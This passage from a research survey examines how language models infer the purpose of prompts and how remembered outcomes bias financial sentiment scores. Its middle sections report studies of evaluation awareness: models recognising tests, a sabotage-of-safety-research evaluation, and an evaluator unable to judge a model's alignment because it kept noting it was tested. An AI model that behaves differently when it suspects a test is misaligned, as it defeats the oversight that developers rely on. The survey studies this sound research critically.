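Deleting the sentence cuts the odds by a factor of 100, but the probability falls only from 99% to 57%, because the sentence mostly confirmed what the other cues already suggested. Removing the ticker and the date lowers it to 18%. The published goal-blind prompt matches the middle row.

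Experiments that compare a goal-aware prompt with a goal-blind one can therefore underestimate the effect of knowing the purpose. If that knowledge would move the average score by Δ, the goal-aware prompt moves it by 0.99Δ and the goal-blind prompt by 0.57Δ. A researcher who subtracts one from the other finds 0.42Δ and may treat the goal-blind scores as undistorted, although both sets of scores contain more than half of the possible distortion.

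It is unclear whether anything like this happened in the earnings-call experiment. There was no sign that remembered returns influenced the goal-blind sentiment scores, but remembered earnings may have influenced the goal-blind competition scores.

The example also assumes, by multiplying the ratios, that the cues are independent once the purpose is fixed. People who include tickers and month-end dates probably tend to ask for numbers too, whatever they are working on, so the cues' combined ratio is less than 6 × 2. Deleting the ticker may do less than the table suggests, since an earnings call usually mentions the company's name many times. The formula also leaves out any look-ahead bias that the ticker and the date cause.

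### Recognising an experiment from its instructions

Researchers can measure p(g | prompt) directly by showing models a prompt and asking what it is for. The largest study of this kind concerns social simulations, in which researchers let several language-model agents interact and look for human group behaviour such as conformity or polarisation. An agent that recognises the experiment might produce the textbook result because it already knows what that result is.

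*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) audits 576 such simulations from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. The acronym stands for six requirements: Profile, Interaction, Memory, Minimal-Control, Unawareness and Realism. Minimal-Control means the instructions don't tell agents to show the behaviour under study. Unawareness means the agents don't know the hypothesis, the design or the evaluation criteria. A prompt can fail this requirement without stating any of these things if the set-up is famous enough.

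To test unawareness, the researchers gave each simulation's instructions to six models from different developers, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, and asked them to infer what was being simulated and what result the experimenters expected. Three language models then judged the guesses, counting a guess as correct only if it named the phenomenon and described its mechanism. The guesses were correct in 65.2% of cases, with individual models ranging from 60.4% to 72.0%. These percentages exclude studies with missing prompts and are consistent with a total of about 475 simulations rather than 576.

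The rates vary widely with the type of experiment. Models identified about 95% of bargaining games, 91% of public-goods games and 84% of studies of conformity and peer influence, but only 25% of open-ended agent societies and 8% of simulations of crowd movement (just ten studies). Classic experiments appear in many textbooks and papers, so a model can identify them from a few features of the set-up.

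Textbooks don't describe a particular researcher's plan for a set of scores, so the 65.2% doesn't apply to scoring prompts. But turning company documents into sentiment scores and testing them against returns is a standard design in finance, and a model trained on that literature may well associate the prompt with the design. The purpose of a label for an unusual in-house project should be much harder to infer.

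In an earlier pilot review of 39 papers, older models including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4 identified the goal in 50.8% of cases. *The PIMMUR Principles* takes the rise to 65.2% as a sign that the problem gets worse as models become more capable. But the newer models were also tested on a different and much larger set of papers, and the recognition rates above show how much the choice of papers matters. Running the newer models on the original 39 papers would separate the effect of the models from the effect of the papers.

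The audit also shows what guesses six recent models can produce when prompted. The original simulations mostly ran on other, often much older models, and nobody prompted those agents to guess. To test whether recognition had changed the results, the researchers reproduced five published experiments and modified each to meet the principles.

| Experiment | What the reproduction changed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
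| Fake news | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | Share of agents who believed the news fell from 56.1% to 32.8% |
| Telephone game | Removed an instruction to pass messages on "as accurately as possible" | Messages drifted from the original faster |
| Herd effect | Replaced a count of other agents' answers with conversation | Agents switched to the group's answer less often |
| Network growth | Hid how many friends each agent had, and added profiles and conversation | No detectable difference |
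| Social balance | Hid who was friends with whom, and added profiles and conversation | Balanced relationships fell from 60.7% to 34.4% |

The fake-news and telephone-game experiments changed only what the agents were told to do, so they test Minimal-Control. The herd-effect and network-growth experiments changed both how agents interacted and how recognisable the set-up was. The researchers tested the principles separately only for social balance. Enforcing Interaction alone had almost no effect on the balanced share, while enforcing Profile lowered it by 14 percentage points and enforcing Unawareness lowered it by 26.

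Even that test doesn't isolate unawareness. Social balance theory holds that people tend to befriend their enemies' enemies. The original prompt told each agent how the other two felt about each other, while agents in the "unaware" version had to work this out from a group conversation. An agent that doesn't know the other two are enemies can't side with one against the other, even if it has recognised the experiment. Some of the 26 points could therefore come from missing facts. The agents' reasoning in the original version often cited the theory by name, which gives some support to the recognition account. A cleaner test would give agents the same facts in both versions and change only whether they could recognise the theory.

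The audit offers no way to suppress a model's knowledge of famous experiments, but it suggests using models trained only on historical text. A model trained on text from before 1950, for example, couldn't recognise an experiment devised later.

### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it rather than using it. The inference has the same form as before, but g is now either "test" or "real use". Researchers have studied this case more than any other because developers rely partly on tests to decide whether to release a model, and the tests are informative only if the model behaves the same way in real use.

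Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) assembled 746 transcripts of conversations and coding sessions for *EvalDetectBench*, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. A model answers up to five yes-or-no questions about where each transcript came from, and the transcript's score is the share of answers that point to an evaluation. They summarise accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Across 12 models, the values ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model did best in each of the three companies' families. This is stronger evidence than the PIMMUR comparison that newer models are better at such guesses, because all the models were tested on the same benchmarks.

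How well a model appears to recognise a test depends a good deal on the questions it is asked. Questions that work well for one model can do little better than chance for another, so Li and colleagues chose a separate set for each. They also found that 11.25% of the variation in scores for real transcripts was due to which model had written them. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's sessions as the most like real use. Models that seem to recognise a test may therefore be responding partly to writing style.

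#### Format and content

Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small open models whether a prompt came from a test or from real use, and why. Another model sorted the explanations by type. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned the format of the prompt, such as multiple-choice options, or obviously artificial details, such as made-up website names. As models approached 12 billion parameters, this share fell to about 60%, and around 35% of the reasons involved remembering a particular benchmark or working out what the question was meant to test.

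The explanations might not reflect how the models reached their answers. For two of the models, Singh and Chaudhary also estimated how much each token contributed. The top 5% of tokens carried about 70% of the signal in the smaller model, Phi-3 Mini, and about 45% in the larger one, Phi-3 Medium. This fits the idea that small models rely on a few telltale phrases while larger ones use the whole prompt.

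A language model then rewrote 200 prompts that the models had confidently classified as tests, replacing test-like phrasing with more natural wording. This changed the classification of 48.2% of the prompts on average, with averages of 54% for the three smallest models and 42.5% for the three largest. Adding a vector that suppressed the models' internal representation of a test raised the overall average to about 70%.

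The trend covers only models with up to about 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and the outcome measured is the label a model gives to the prompt rather than its behaviour on a task. If the trend continues, rewording a prompt will become less effective at hiding its purpose, because models would infer the purpose from the content, which is harder to change than the phrasing.

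#### When the task gives the test away

The UK AI Security Institute ran into this limit when it tried to build a realistic test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company. The paper distinguishes two sources of evaluation awareness. The environment can reveal a test through implausible tools or odd replies from a simulated user, and the task can reveal it because few real users ask for what the test requires.

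To make the environment realistic, the team studied how the coding assistant Claude Code communicates with its model and built a close imitation. They summarised the tasks in records of their own staff's Claude Code sessions and had the models do the same tasks in the imitation. They then showed models one real and one simulated transcript and asked them to pick the simulated one. Most did worse than chance, and the best, the pre-release Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

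The sabotage scenarios remained easy to tell from real use, even in the improved environment. The models often noted, correctly, that the situation was sensitive and high-stakes. Souly and colleagues think this difference may be unavoidable, because the risks they test for arise only in situations where models aren't yet used. They add that it needn't invalidate a test, because if the same kinds of task came up in real use, a model would have the same suspicions, and its behaviour in the test would still be representative.

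The distinction between cues in the environment and cues in the task is also useful for scoring. A ticker, a month-end date and a revealing file name belong to the environment, and a researcher can often remove them. The request to rate business sentiment is the task, and without it there would be nothing to measure. A cue in the task may still bias the scores, but it is present however the researcher later uses them, so it doesn't make the scores differ between uses.

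The pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned unprompted, in 12.7% of cases when it answered directly and 17.1% when it reasoned first, that it might be in a test. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the team couldn't see its reasoning. A model that mentioned a test didn't necessarily believe it was in one. Often it raised the possibility, carried on with the task and later reasoned as though the situation were real.

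Developers report similar observations in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's tests. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows explicit mentions of testing rising from 20% to 80% during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 Anthropic document reporting that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

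Such counts are a lower bound, since a model can recognize a cue without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that, in six models, a simple classifier trained on internal activations could distinguish test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. The activations therefore contain information about whether a prompt is a test, but this result doesn't show whether the models use it.

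### Guessing a purpose and acting on it

Human subjects who guess an experiment's purpose may also act on it. *The PIMMUR Principles* cites a 1959 experiment in which Orne found the expected effect only among subjects who could state the hypothesis. For language models, researchers increasingly measure guessing and acting separately. Li and colleagues define evaluation awareness as the ability to recognise a test, leaving aside whether a model tends to consider if it is being tested or to act on its conclusion. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, separately examines whether models detect tests, whether detection changes their safety behaviour and whether the apparent detection is just a reaction to format. It argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which of these they measure.

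Some evidence suggests that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers amplified or suppressed a model's internal representation of being tested and saw its safety-relevant behaviour change. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the prompt stayed the same.

The best counter-evidence comes from PsyAgentBench, a set of classic psychology experiments adapted for language models. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) ran each experiment in two versions, one that named it in the system prompt and one that presented the same task as a routine exercise. Bose also used both the textbook materials and invented ones with the same structure, which a model is less likely to have seen.

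In Asch's conformity experiment, several people secretly working with the experimenter give the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, to test whether the real subject goes along with them. In Bose's version, five scripted agents gave the wrong answer before the model responded. With the textbook materials, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B conformed in 0% of trials when the prompt didn't name the experiment and in 83.3% when it did. The human rate is around 37%. When the experiment was named, the model often gave the right answer in its explanation but then agreed with the group.

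The table gives the results for gpt-oss-120B in four of the experiments. Conformity is the share of trials in which the model followed the group. The framing effect is the difference in how often the model picks a safe option when the prompt describes outcomes as gains rather than losses. The anchoring index is 0 if an irrelevant number does not affect the model's estimate and 1 if the model repeats the number. The sunk-cost effect is the increase in how often the model continues a failing project when the prompt mentions past investment in it.

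| Effect | Textbook materials: unnamed | Textbook materials: named | Invented materials: unnamed | Invented materials: named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conformity | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% |
| Framing | 0.020 | 0.619 | 0.019 | 0.787 |
| Anchoring | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.951 | 1.010 |
| Sunk cost | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Conformity and framing effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. Anchoring depended on whether the model knew the answer, and naming the experiment made almost no difference. With an invented quantity, the anchor is the only information available, so repeating it may be sensible. Nothing produced a sunk-cost effect. In the formula, μ_R − μ_0 is large for conformity and framing and close to zero for anchoring and sunk cost, so hiding the purpose from the model would do little to reduce anchoring.

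Naming doesn't affect every model. Two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, conformed in less than 1% of trials with or without the name. Bose ran the other experiments only on gpt-oss-120B, so the overall pattern may be specific to that model.

The conformity result also allows a rough check on the formula. Suppose that the model was certain of the purpose when the prompt named the experiment, where it conformed 83.3% of the time, and that it would never conform if it were certain it wasn't in a conformity experiment. When the prompt didn't name the experiment, the model conformed in none of 120 trials, so the true rate could be as high as 3.1%. The formula then implies that the model gave the Asch experiment a probability of at most about 4% (3.1/83.3) in those trials.

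That is surprisingly low for such a famous set-up. In the PIMMUR audit, other models identified 84% of the conformity studies from their instructions. Bose didn't ask gpt-oss-120B what the unnamed task was about, so perhaps it missed the resemblance. It may also have recognised the experiment and simply answered the question, in which case the model's own guess has much less influence than a label in the prompt. Bose points out that the name could work as an implicit instruction to behave like a subject in that experiment. Giving the model the wrong name for a task would help to distinguish these explanations. If calling an anchoring task a conformity experiment produced conformity, the label would be the cause, but he hasn't run that test yet.

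Explicit instructions also had strong effects in a large study of another kind of behaviour. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) independently varied 12 features of simulated workplaces and measured how often 23 models did something the people in charge wouldn't approve of, such as suppressing a message. Three of the four features with the largest effects were explicit instructions: a stated goal, a warning against unapproved actions, and guidance on whether to act independently. The fourth was a conflict between the model's goals and the humans' goals. A hint that people would review the model's actions was not among the four. The study didn't test whether models inferred anything, but it suggests caution in assuming that an implied purpose has as much influence as a stated one.

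Purpose can also determine whether a model answers at all. In another of Bose's experiments, gpt-oss-120B had to divide points between members of two arbitrary groups. With realistic group names, it refused in 14.4% of cases when the prompt didn't name the experiment and in 23.8% when it did. With explicitly fictional groups, naming the experiment lowered refusals from 19.4% to 10.0%. A researcher who looks only at the returned scores would then be comparing different subsets of the items.

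Someone who uses a model to score texts can, like an auditor, ask it to guess the purpose of a prompt, but this estimates only p(g | prompt). The effect on the scores also depends on μ_R − μ_0, and the simplest way to look for that difference is to state the purpose and see whether the scores change. If they don't, weaker cues to the same purpose are unlikely to matter much. If they do, as in the earnings-call experiment, the goal-blind scores might still be free of the bias, like gpt-oss-120B's answers in the unnamed Asch trials, or they might contain less of it. Distinguishing these cases requires removing the remaining cues one at a time, starting with the ticker and the date.

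## Outcomes the model already knows, and instructions to ignore them

The model can use the ticker and the date to guess the purpose of a score and to recall facts about that company in that month. What it can recall determines how much a leaked purpose inflates the results.

In the simple version of the joint objective, a goal-aware score is the model's sentiment estimate plus λ times its implicit forecast of the return, measured from the average. If the forecast makes the best use of the available information, the covariance between the added term and the actual return y is

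$$\operatorname{Cov}\big(\lambda(E[y\mid x,w]-\bar y),\,y\big)=\lambda\,R^2\,\operatorname{Var}(y)$$

where R² is the share of the variance in returns that the transcript x and the weights w together explain. Monthly returns are hard to predict, so a transcript alone might explain 1%. If the weights hold a rough memory of the return itself, the share might be 50%, and the same λ then adds fifty times as much covariance. (Both percentages are invented.)

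The weights do seem to hold such memories for large companies. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o for month-end share prices, giving it only the stock and the date. For the largest fifth of companies, its answers for 2014 to September 2023 were off by 3.2% on average, and they matched the direction of change from the previous month 79.5% of the time. After the training cutoff, the error was 27.3% and the direction was right 46.4% of the time. For the smallest fifth, the direction was no better than chance even before the cutoff. The earnings-call experiment also used large companies, from the S&P 500, but it used GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model distilled from GPT-4o that may remember less.

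A model's memory of an outcome can also be wrong. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) found that confident false recall contributed more than missing knowledge to the disagreement between models' forecasts and the market's. A score based on a false memory would add noise to a regression instead of inflating the result.

Naming an outcome in the prompt should have little effect if the model never learned what happened. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a prompt that named the outcome: it asked GPT-4o-mini to read earnings calls and estimate the probability that the rating agency S&P would downgrade the company's credit within a year. The scores predicted downgrades no better before the model's training cutoff than after it, with a slope of 0.061 after the cutoff and 0.005 lower before it. Downgrades get less press coverage than share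 prices, so the model may never have learned most of them. The estimated difference is imprecise, though, and doesn't rule out a pre-cutoff advantage of nearly half the slope.

### The First Republic Bank trace

GPT-4o-mini returned only a number, so Cao and colleagues also ran the experiment on GPT-5, which reasons in text before it answers. They publish the reasoning for one case, First Republic Bank in April 2023. The month to be scored ended on April 28, four days after the call and three days before the bank was seized.

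Under the goal-blind prompt, GPT-5 wrote that deposits had stabilised, that the bank had kept 97% of its client relationships, and that its liquidity was more than twice its uninsured deposits. It called the sentiment "cautiously optimistic" and gave a score of 0.30. Under the goal-aware prompt, it gave more weight to the emergency borrowing, the suspended dividend and the plan to cut 20–25% of staff. It first estimated a score between −0.38 and −0.5, then wrote that sentiment was probably very low "leading up to their failure on May 1, 2023", and gave a final score of −0.55.

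A transcript from April 24 can't contain the date of a seizure on May 1, so the date must have come from the weights. The trace shows that GPT-5 had learned about the failure and that this knowledge can appear in a scoring task where nobody asked for it. The prompt mentioned returns up to April 28, so the failure wasn't the outcome it concerned. The model apparently drew on whatever it had learned about what happened to the bank.

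It is much harder to say how much knowing about the failure moved the score. The model's estimate was already between −0.38 and −0.5 when it mentioned the failure, so at most 0.17 of the 0.85-point gap between the two scores followed the explicit mention. The rest might reflect the model using the same knowledge without saying so, or a more pessimistic reading of the call. An analyst who didn't know the outcome could easily have found a suspended dividend and large job cuts alarming.

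The two traces also can't establish that the stated purpose caused the difference, because Cao and colleagues show only one run per prompt, for a bank they chose as a salient illustration. Running each prompt several dozen times, on many companies that later failed, would show how often the model mentions the failure with and without the stated purpose.

The lack of any mention of the failure in the goal-blind trace also doesn't prove that the model ignored it. *Fake Date Tests* (2026), a study of macroeconomic forecasts, argues that a model can use later events stored in its weights without mentioning them in its explanation. The score is better evidence than the reasoning here, since a model that relied heavily on the bank's failure would probably not have given 0.30.

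### Asking the model to audit itself

Cao and colleagues next tried to cancel the bias by adding an instruction to the goal-aware prompt. It has three steps:

1. The model decides on the score that it believes best predicts returns.
2. It acts as an "Adversarial Auditor" and identifies where that score panders to its knowledge of the company's actual share performance around the date.
3. It gives a "Regularized Score", which penalises the first score wherever that score relied on hindsight or reputation instead of the words of the transcript.

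With this instruction, the pre-cutoff slope on Diff (now the audited goal-aware percentile minus the goal-blind one) fell by about 45%, from 0.682 to 0.373, and the remaining slope is significant only at the 10% level. With controls for company size and book-to-market ratio, the slope fell from 0.724 to 0.426.

Cao and colleagues conclude that the instruction reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it. They may be right, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish either claim. A 95% interval for the remaining slope runs from about −0.05 to 0.79, which includes both zero and the original slope of 0.682. The test for a break at the cutoff gives p = 0.157, compared with 0.046 without the audit. They don't test whether the two slopes differ, and the samples don't quite match, because the audited regression has about 1,000 more observations.

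The wording of the instruction also undermines its purpose. Step 1 is a direct request for the best predictor of returns, whereas the goal-aware prompt was a request for sentiment that mentioned the regression in passing. Step 2 then mentions the company's share performance around the date, which the model is supposed to leave out. And if GPT-4o-mini still returned only a number, it could not write down the first score or the audit. A model might do better if it wrote out all three steps, or if it were told only to score the words of the transcript, but the experiment tested neither.

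### Forbidding the use of later knowledge

A simpler instruction gives the model a false cutoff date and forbids it to use later information. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only knowledge from before 2011, then asked for US economic growth in each quarter from 1990 to 2023. They put the instruction in the system prompt, in the user's message, or in both. The table covers the quarters after the false cutoff, and its last column shows the share of answers that correctly placed growth above or below 2.5%.

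| Position of the instruction | Answers | Refusals | Average error (percentage points) | Correct side of 2.5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt only | 50 | 1 | 0.05 | 98.0% |
| User's message only | 18 | 32 | 0.61 | 66.7% |
| Both | 13 | 38 | 0.59 | 69.2% |

The instruction failed completely when it appeared only in the system prompt. The model still predicted a decade of growth to within 0.05 points, which no forecaster limited to what was known in 2010 could do. Putting the instruction in the user's message changed the model's behaviour a great deal, mostly by making it refuse. Each refusal leaves a missing value in the data when someone is scoring thousands of transcripts.

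The evidence on share indices is clearer. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o a false cutoff of December 31, 2015 and asked for the S&P 500's daily closing level. For dates after that, up to 2023, the average error was 0.03%. When they moved the false cutoff to the day before each date, the error was 0.81%. This second result is weak evidence that the model used what it already knew, because yesterday's close is usually a good guess for today's. When the model had the two previous closes and was asked about days after its real cutoff, its error was 0.64%. The direction of the daily change is better evidence, since the model got it right 69.6% of the time despite the instruction, compared with 54.4% for days after its real cutoff.

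Lopez-Lira and colleagues also argue that researchers can't validate this kind of instruction even when it appears to work. The researcher wants to know what the model would have answered if its training had stopped at the earlier date. But an accurate answer might come from skill or memory, and an inaccurate one from real ignorance or from a model that remembers the outcome and imitates someone who doesn't. They prove that, without further assumptions, the outputs therefore carry no information about the answer the researcher wants. The proof describes the worst case. In practice, a researcher can often show that an instruction failed, but not that it succeeded, because answers can be so accurate that memory is the only plausible explanation, as with the index levels.

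Newer studies have found similar results. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Gao and colleagues in which cutoffs set in the prompt only partly suppressed later facts. In *Fake Date Tests*, the model Kimi-K2 Instruct had to forecast from data up to November 15, 2005, but it often cited interest-rate cuts and financial stress from after that date. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) tries a more elaborate instruction that has the model list relevant events and their years before it answers. A year after the false cutoff would show that the instruction had failed, but the model could still use later facts without listing them.

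All these instructions rely on a model being able to tell which of its knowledge is too recent. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) tests this with 2,226 facts about the economy, share prices and policy decisions. The model picks a value and states whether it knows the answer, so the test can separately identify where its knowledge ends and where it stops claiming to know.

### Scoring only texts from after the cutoff

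Some tasks need no protection from hindsight. Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest asking whether an analyst's answer would change if the analyst knew what happened next. The answer would stay the same for extracting a reported revenue figure but not for rating sentiment, because a cheerful 2007 article about housing reads differently to anyone who knows about the 2008 financial crisis.

For tasks that fail, the most direct control is to use texts and outcomes that postdate the training data. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, show that a model's accuracy in a sample reflects genuine prediction only if the sample doesn't overlap with the training data, including data from later training stages. They recommend using models with published weights, and documents that appeared after the weights were published. The weights can't have been trained on text written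 after their release, so researchers don't have to rely on a stated cutoff.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o a day's front-page headlines from *The Wall Street Journal* and asked for the date. It gave the exact date for 47.0% of days before its training cutoff and 7.9% of days after it. *MemTrial* (2026), a study of models that choose investments, found that the portfolios chosen by five of the six models with a published cutoff did worse after that cutoff than an equal split across the available assets.

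Lopez-Lira and colleagues call the later answers essentially random, but 7.9% is well above chance, since a random guess among the roughly 500 days after the cutoff would be right about 0.2% of the time. Either many headlines reveal their dates or the training data run somewhat past the stated cutoff. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026), a review of trading tests, notes that nobody has independently verified the training cutoffs developers state.

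The main drawback is a short sample, such as the 15 months in the earnings-call experiment, and the method can't be used to study the 2008 crisis. Researchers can avoid the overlap entirely by collecting scores before the outcome exists. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* does this by asking for economic indicators before their official release, but researchers then have to wait for events to happen before they get results.

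### Hiding the company and the date

Researchers who need older texts often remove the details that identify the company, so that the model can't recall what happened to it. In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) replaced approximate matches to the company's name in news headlines with "Blahblahblah". They also replaced up to 20 of its products and services, since a headline about a new iPhone identifies Apple without naming it. GPT-3.5 then judged whether each headline was good or bad for the share price, and Glasserman and Lin simulated buying on good news and selling short on bad news.

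Within the training period, the anonymised headlines did better than the originals. The researchers had expected the opposite, because the model could use what it remembered. With headlines from Thomson Reuters, the average daily return was 13.84 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) for the anonymised version and 10.74 for the original, a difference of 3.10. (The paper's text reports 4.37 because it subtracts the standard deviations instead of the means.) With a second set of headlines, the returns were 30.97 and 25.08, but that difference is only borderline significant.

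Glasserman and Lin conclude that look-ahead bias must be smaller than a "distraction effect", in which general knowledge about a company interferes with the reading of a headline. Later work disagrees, partly because Glasserman and Lin count only knowledge of the returns immediately after the news as look-ahead bias. One of their examples is Pfizer's announcement that it would buy Allergan for $160 billion. GPT-3.5 rated this as bad news for Allergan when the text included the name and as good news when the name was removed. The shares rose 6% at first, but the deal collapsed six months later. If the model's score reflected knowledge of the collapse, it had look-ahead bias in the usual sense, even though trading on it lost money. Better returns from anonymised text therefore don't show that the original scores were free of hindsight.

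Longer texts are difficult to disguise. Lopez-Lira and colleagues used a language model to mask names, numbers, places and dates in executives' opening remarks on earnings calls, then asked GPT-4o to identify the company. It identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and in 65.8% of calls by large companies, 40.8% by medium-sized ones and 30.9% by small ones. It recognised a 2018 call by the furniture company Ethan Allen from generic remarks about retail backlogs, design centres and delayed shipments. Short texts are easier to disguise. Given a single masked headline, GPT-4o named the company only 7.5% of the time, even for the largest tenth of companies.

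Wu and colleagues compared two ways of masking whole transcripts. After a standard program replaced names and numbers, GPT-4o-mini could still identify 66.9% of the companies. The second method used a language model to mask the text, check whether the company was still recognisable, and revise the text if it was, for up to three rounds. GPT-4o-mini could then identify only 9.0%. This figure is low partly because the method's own check is similar to the final test. A more capable model might still recognise many of the companies.

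Masking also removes information that the model needs. Wu and colleagues note that a plan to lay off 10,000 employees may signal distress at a failing retailer but discipline at a profitable technology company. They measured the loss on calls from after the cutoff, where the model had no outcomes to remember. A one-standard-deviation rise in the score was associated with a downgrade probability 6.1 percentage points higher when the model read the original transcripts, 4.7 points higher after the simple masking, and 4.9 points higher after the thorough masking. In a regression with both original and masked scores, the masked scores added no detectable predictive power.

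They attribute about 40% of the loss to the model citing different evidence, or none, for a given risk, and the other 60% to the model reading the same passage differently once it no longer knew whose it was. So when masking makes old scores worse predictors, it could have removed hindsight, legitimate information, or both. A researcher needs a post-cutoff sample to tell which, and has little need for masking if that sample is large.

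Hiding only the dates helps even less. In *MemTrial*, models could recall asset returns from a date alone, but they kept their advantage on periods before their training cutoff when the dates were hidden. The other market data in the prompt may have been enough for them to identify the period.

### Models trained only on earlier text

A date-limited model learns only from text written up to a chosen date. To score calls from 2015 to 2020, a researcher would use a series of models, each trained on text that predates the calls it scores. The researcher wouldn't have to suppress hindsight, because the models never learned what happened after those calls.

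*DatedGPT* (2026) trains each such model from scratch on about 100 billion tokens. It compares portfolios based on the models' sentiment scores with portfolios based on scores from versions that had also learned from later text. The average return was 28.3 basis points for the date-limited models that had been trained to follow instructions and 33.0 for the versions with later knowledge. Each version trains on a similar amount of text, so more data is unlikely to explain the gap of 4.7 basis points, which is a reasonable estimate of the look-ahead bias. The gap is smaller for another family of models, PIT-4B, at 29.6 against 32.7. These gaps arise without any change in the stated purpose. A good test of the account given here would be to add a goal-aware sentence to the prompts for both kinds of model, which should widen the gap.

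The weak point is the quality of the models. Retraining a large commercial model for every year of a sample would be far too expensive, so researchers use much smaller ones, which may misread a long and evasive earnings call. Clean training data don't guarantee a useful model either. A fine-tuned version of PIT-4B earned only 5.9 basis points, and the ChronoGPT models performed poorly overall, with or without later knowledge. The method also depends on correct dates. A web page first published in 2012 and revised in 2020 can add eight years of later information to the training data of a model labelled 2012. Instruction-following examples written by a modern model can also introduce later information.

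### Suppressing later knowledge as the model answers

Instead of retraining the model, some researchers adjust its output probabilities while it answers. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* describes one such method, Fin-CAD, which combines a prompt designed to draw out historical knowledge with a technique called context-aware decoding. Techniques of this kind compare the model's probabilities under two prompts. In a common form, with p(s) as the probability of score s under the ordinary prompt and q(s) as its probability under the prompt that draws out memories, the adjusted probability is

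$$\tilde p(s)\propto\frac{p(s)^{1+\alpha}}{q(s)^{\alpha}}$$

The adjustment makes scores that are especially likely under the memory prompt less likely in the final answer. The number α sets its strength.

Suppose a model must choose between −0.5 and 0.3 for a bank that later failed. The memory prompt gives 80% to −0.5, while the ordinary prompt, unaffected by hindsight, gives 50% to each. With α = 1, the adjusted probabilities are 20% for −0.5 and 80% for 0.3. There was no bias to remove, so the correction created one in the opposite direction. To avoid this, α has to match the amount of hindsight in the ordinary answer, which the researcher doesn't know.

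According to the review, Fin-CAD also scales its correction using inputs from after the cutoff, and its developers did not evaluate a version with the scale fixed in advance. Its performance in real time is therefore uncertain. The outcome is also still in the weights, so the objection to instructions to ignore it applies to Fin-CAD too. Lopez-Lira and colleagues extend this objection to models fine-tuned to forget, because someone who sees only the answers can't distinguish a model that has forgotten a fact from one that has learned not to mention it. Questioning the model doesn't show which has happened, since a different prompt might still bring the fact out.

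### Removing the outcome or removing the cue

The controls differ in whether they keep the outcome out of the weights or remove something from the context that would call it up.

| Control | Outcome in the weights? | Cues in the context |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Texts from after the cutoff | No, if the cutoff is accurate | All remain |
| Date-limited model | No, if the training texts are correctly dated | All remain |
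| Names and dates removed | Yes | Fewer, but the content may still identify the company |
| Statement of purpose deleted | Yes | Ticker, date and other hints remain |
| New session | Yes | Earlier conversation gone, current prompt unchanged |
| Instruction to ignore or audit | Yes | All remain, and the instruction may add more |
| Adjusted probabilities | Yes | All remain |

Only the first two remove the outcome, which makes R² small in the covariance formula. Deleting the purpose or starting a new session aims to make λ zero. Because the formula multiplies R² by λ, either change is enough to stop a leaked purpose from inflating the results. However, a known purpose can still distort the scores after the outcome is removed, as the bet about giraffe spots did. Hindsight can also remain in the sentiment estimate when the model doesn't know the purpose, which may be what happened with the goal-blind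 competition scores.

Starting a new session clears the conversation history but doesn't change the model's weights. The goal-blind prompt for First Republic contained no earlier conversation, but it named the bank and the month, and GPT-5 still had the date of the bank's failure in its weights.

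## Isolating sessions and pipeline steps

To test whether earlier conversation can reveal a purpose, Cao and colleagues placed a single exchange before the goal-blind prompt. The user asks, "Do sentiment scores predict stock returns?" The reply is that they have some short-term predictive power, especially around news and social media events, but the effect is modest and fades quickly. The usual scoring request follows, with no mention of returns.

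Diff is now the company's percentile with the exchange minus its percentile without the exchange. Its slope was 0.709 before the knowledge cutoff and 0.096 after it (p = 0.028 for the test that the two slopes are equal). With the explicit sentence about the regression, the slopes were 0.682 and 0.000.

Cao and colleagues conclude that the exchange has "nearly the same influence" on the model's outputs as a stated goal. The similar slopes don't quite show this, because the slope on Diff doesn't measure how far the scores moved. An exchange that moved scores half as far as the stated goal did could still have the same slope. Correlating the two versions of Diff would show whether the exchange and the stated goal moved the same companies' scores in the same direction.

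The exchange is also a strong hint, because it mentions both sentiment scores and stock returns. The paper reports no placebo conversation, such as an exchange of the same length about how companies schedule their earnings calls. Without one, we can't tell how much of the result depends on the topic.

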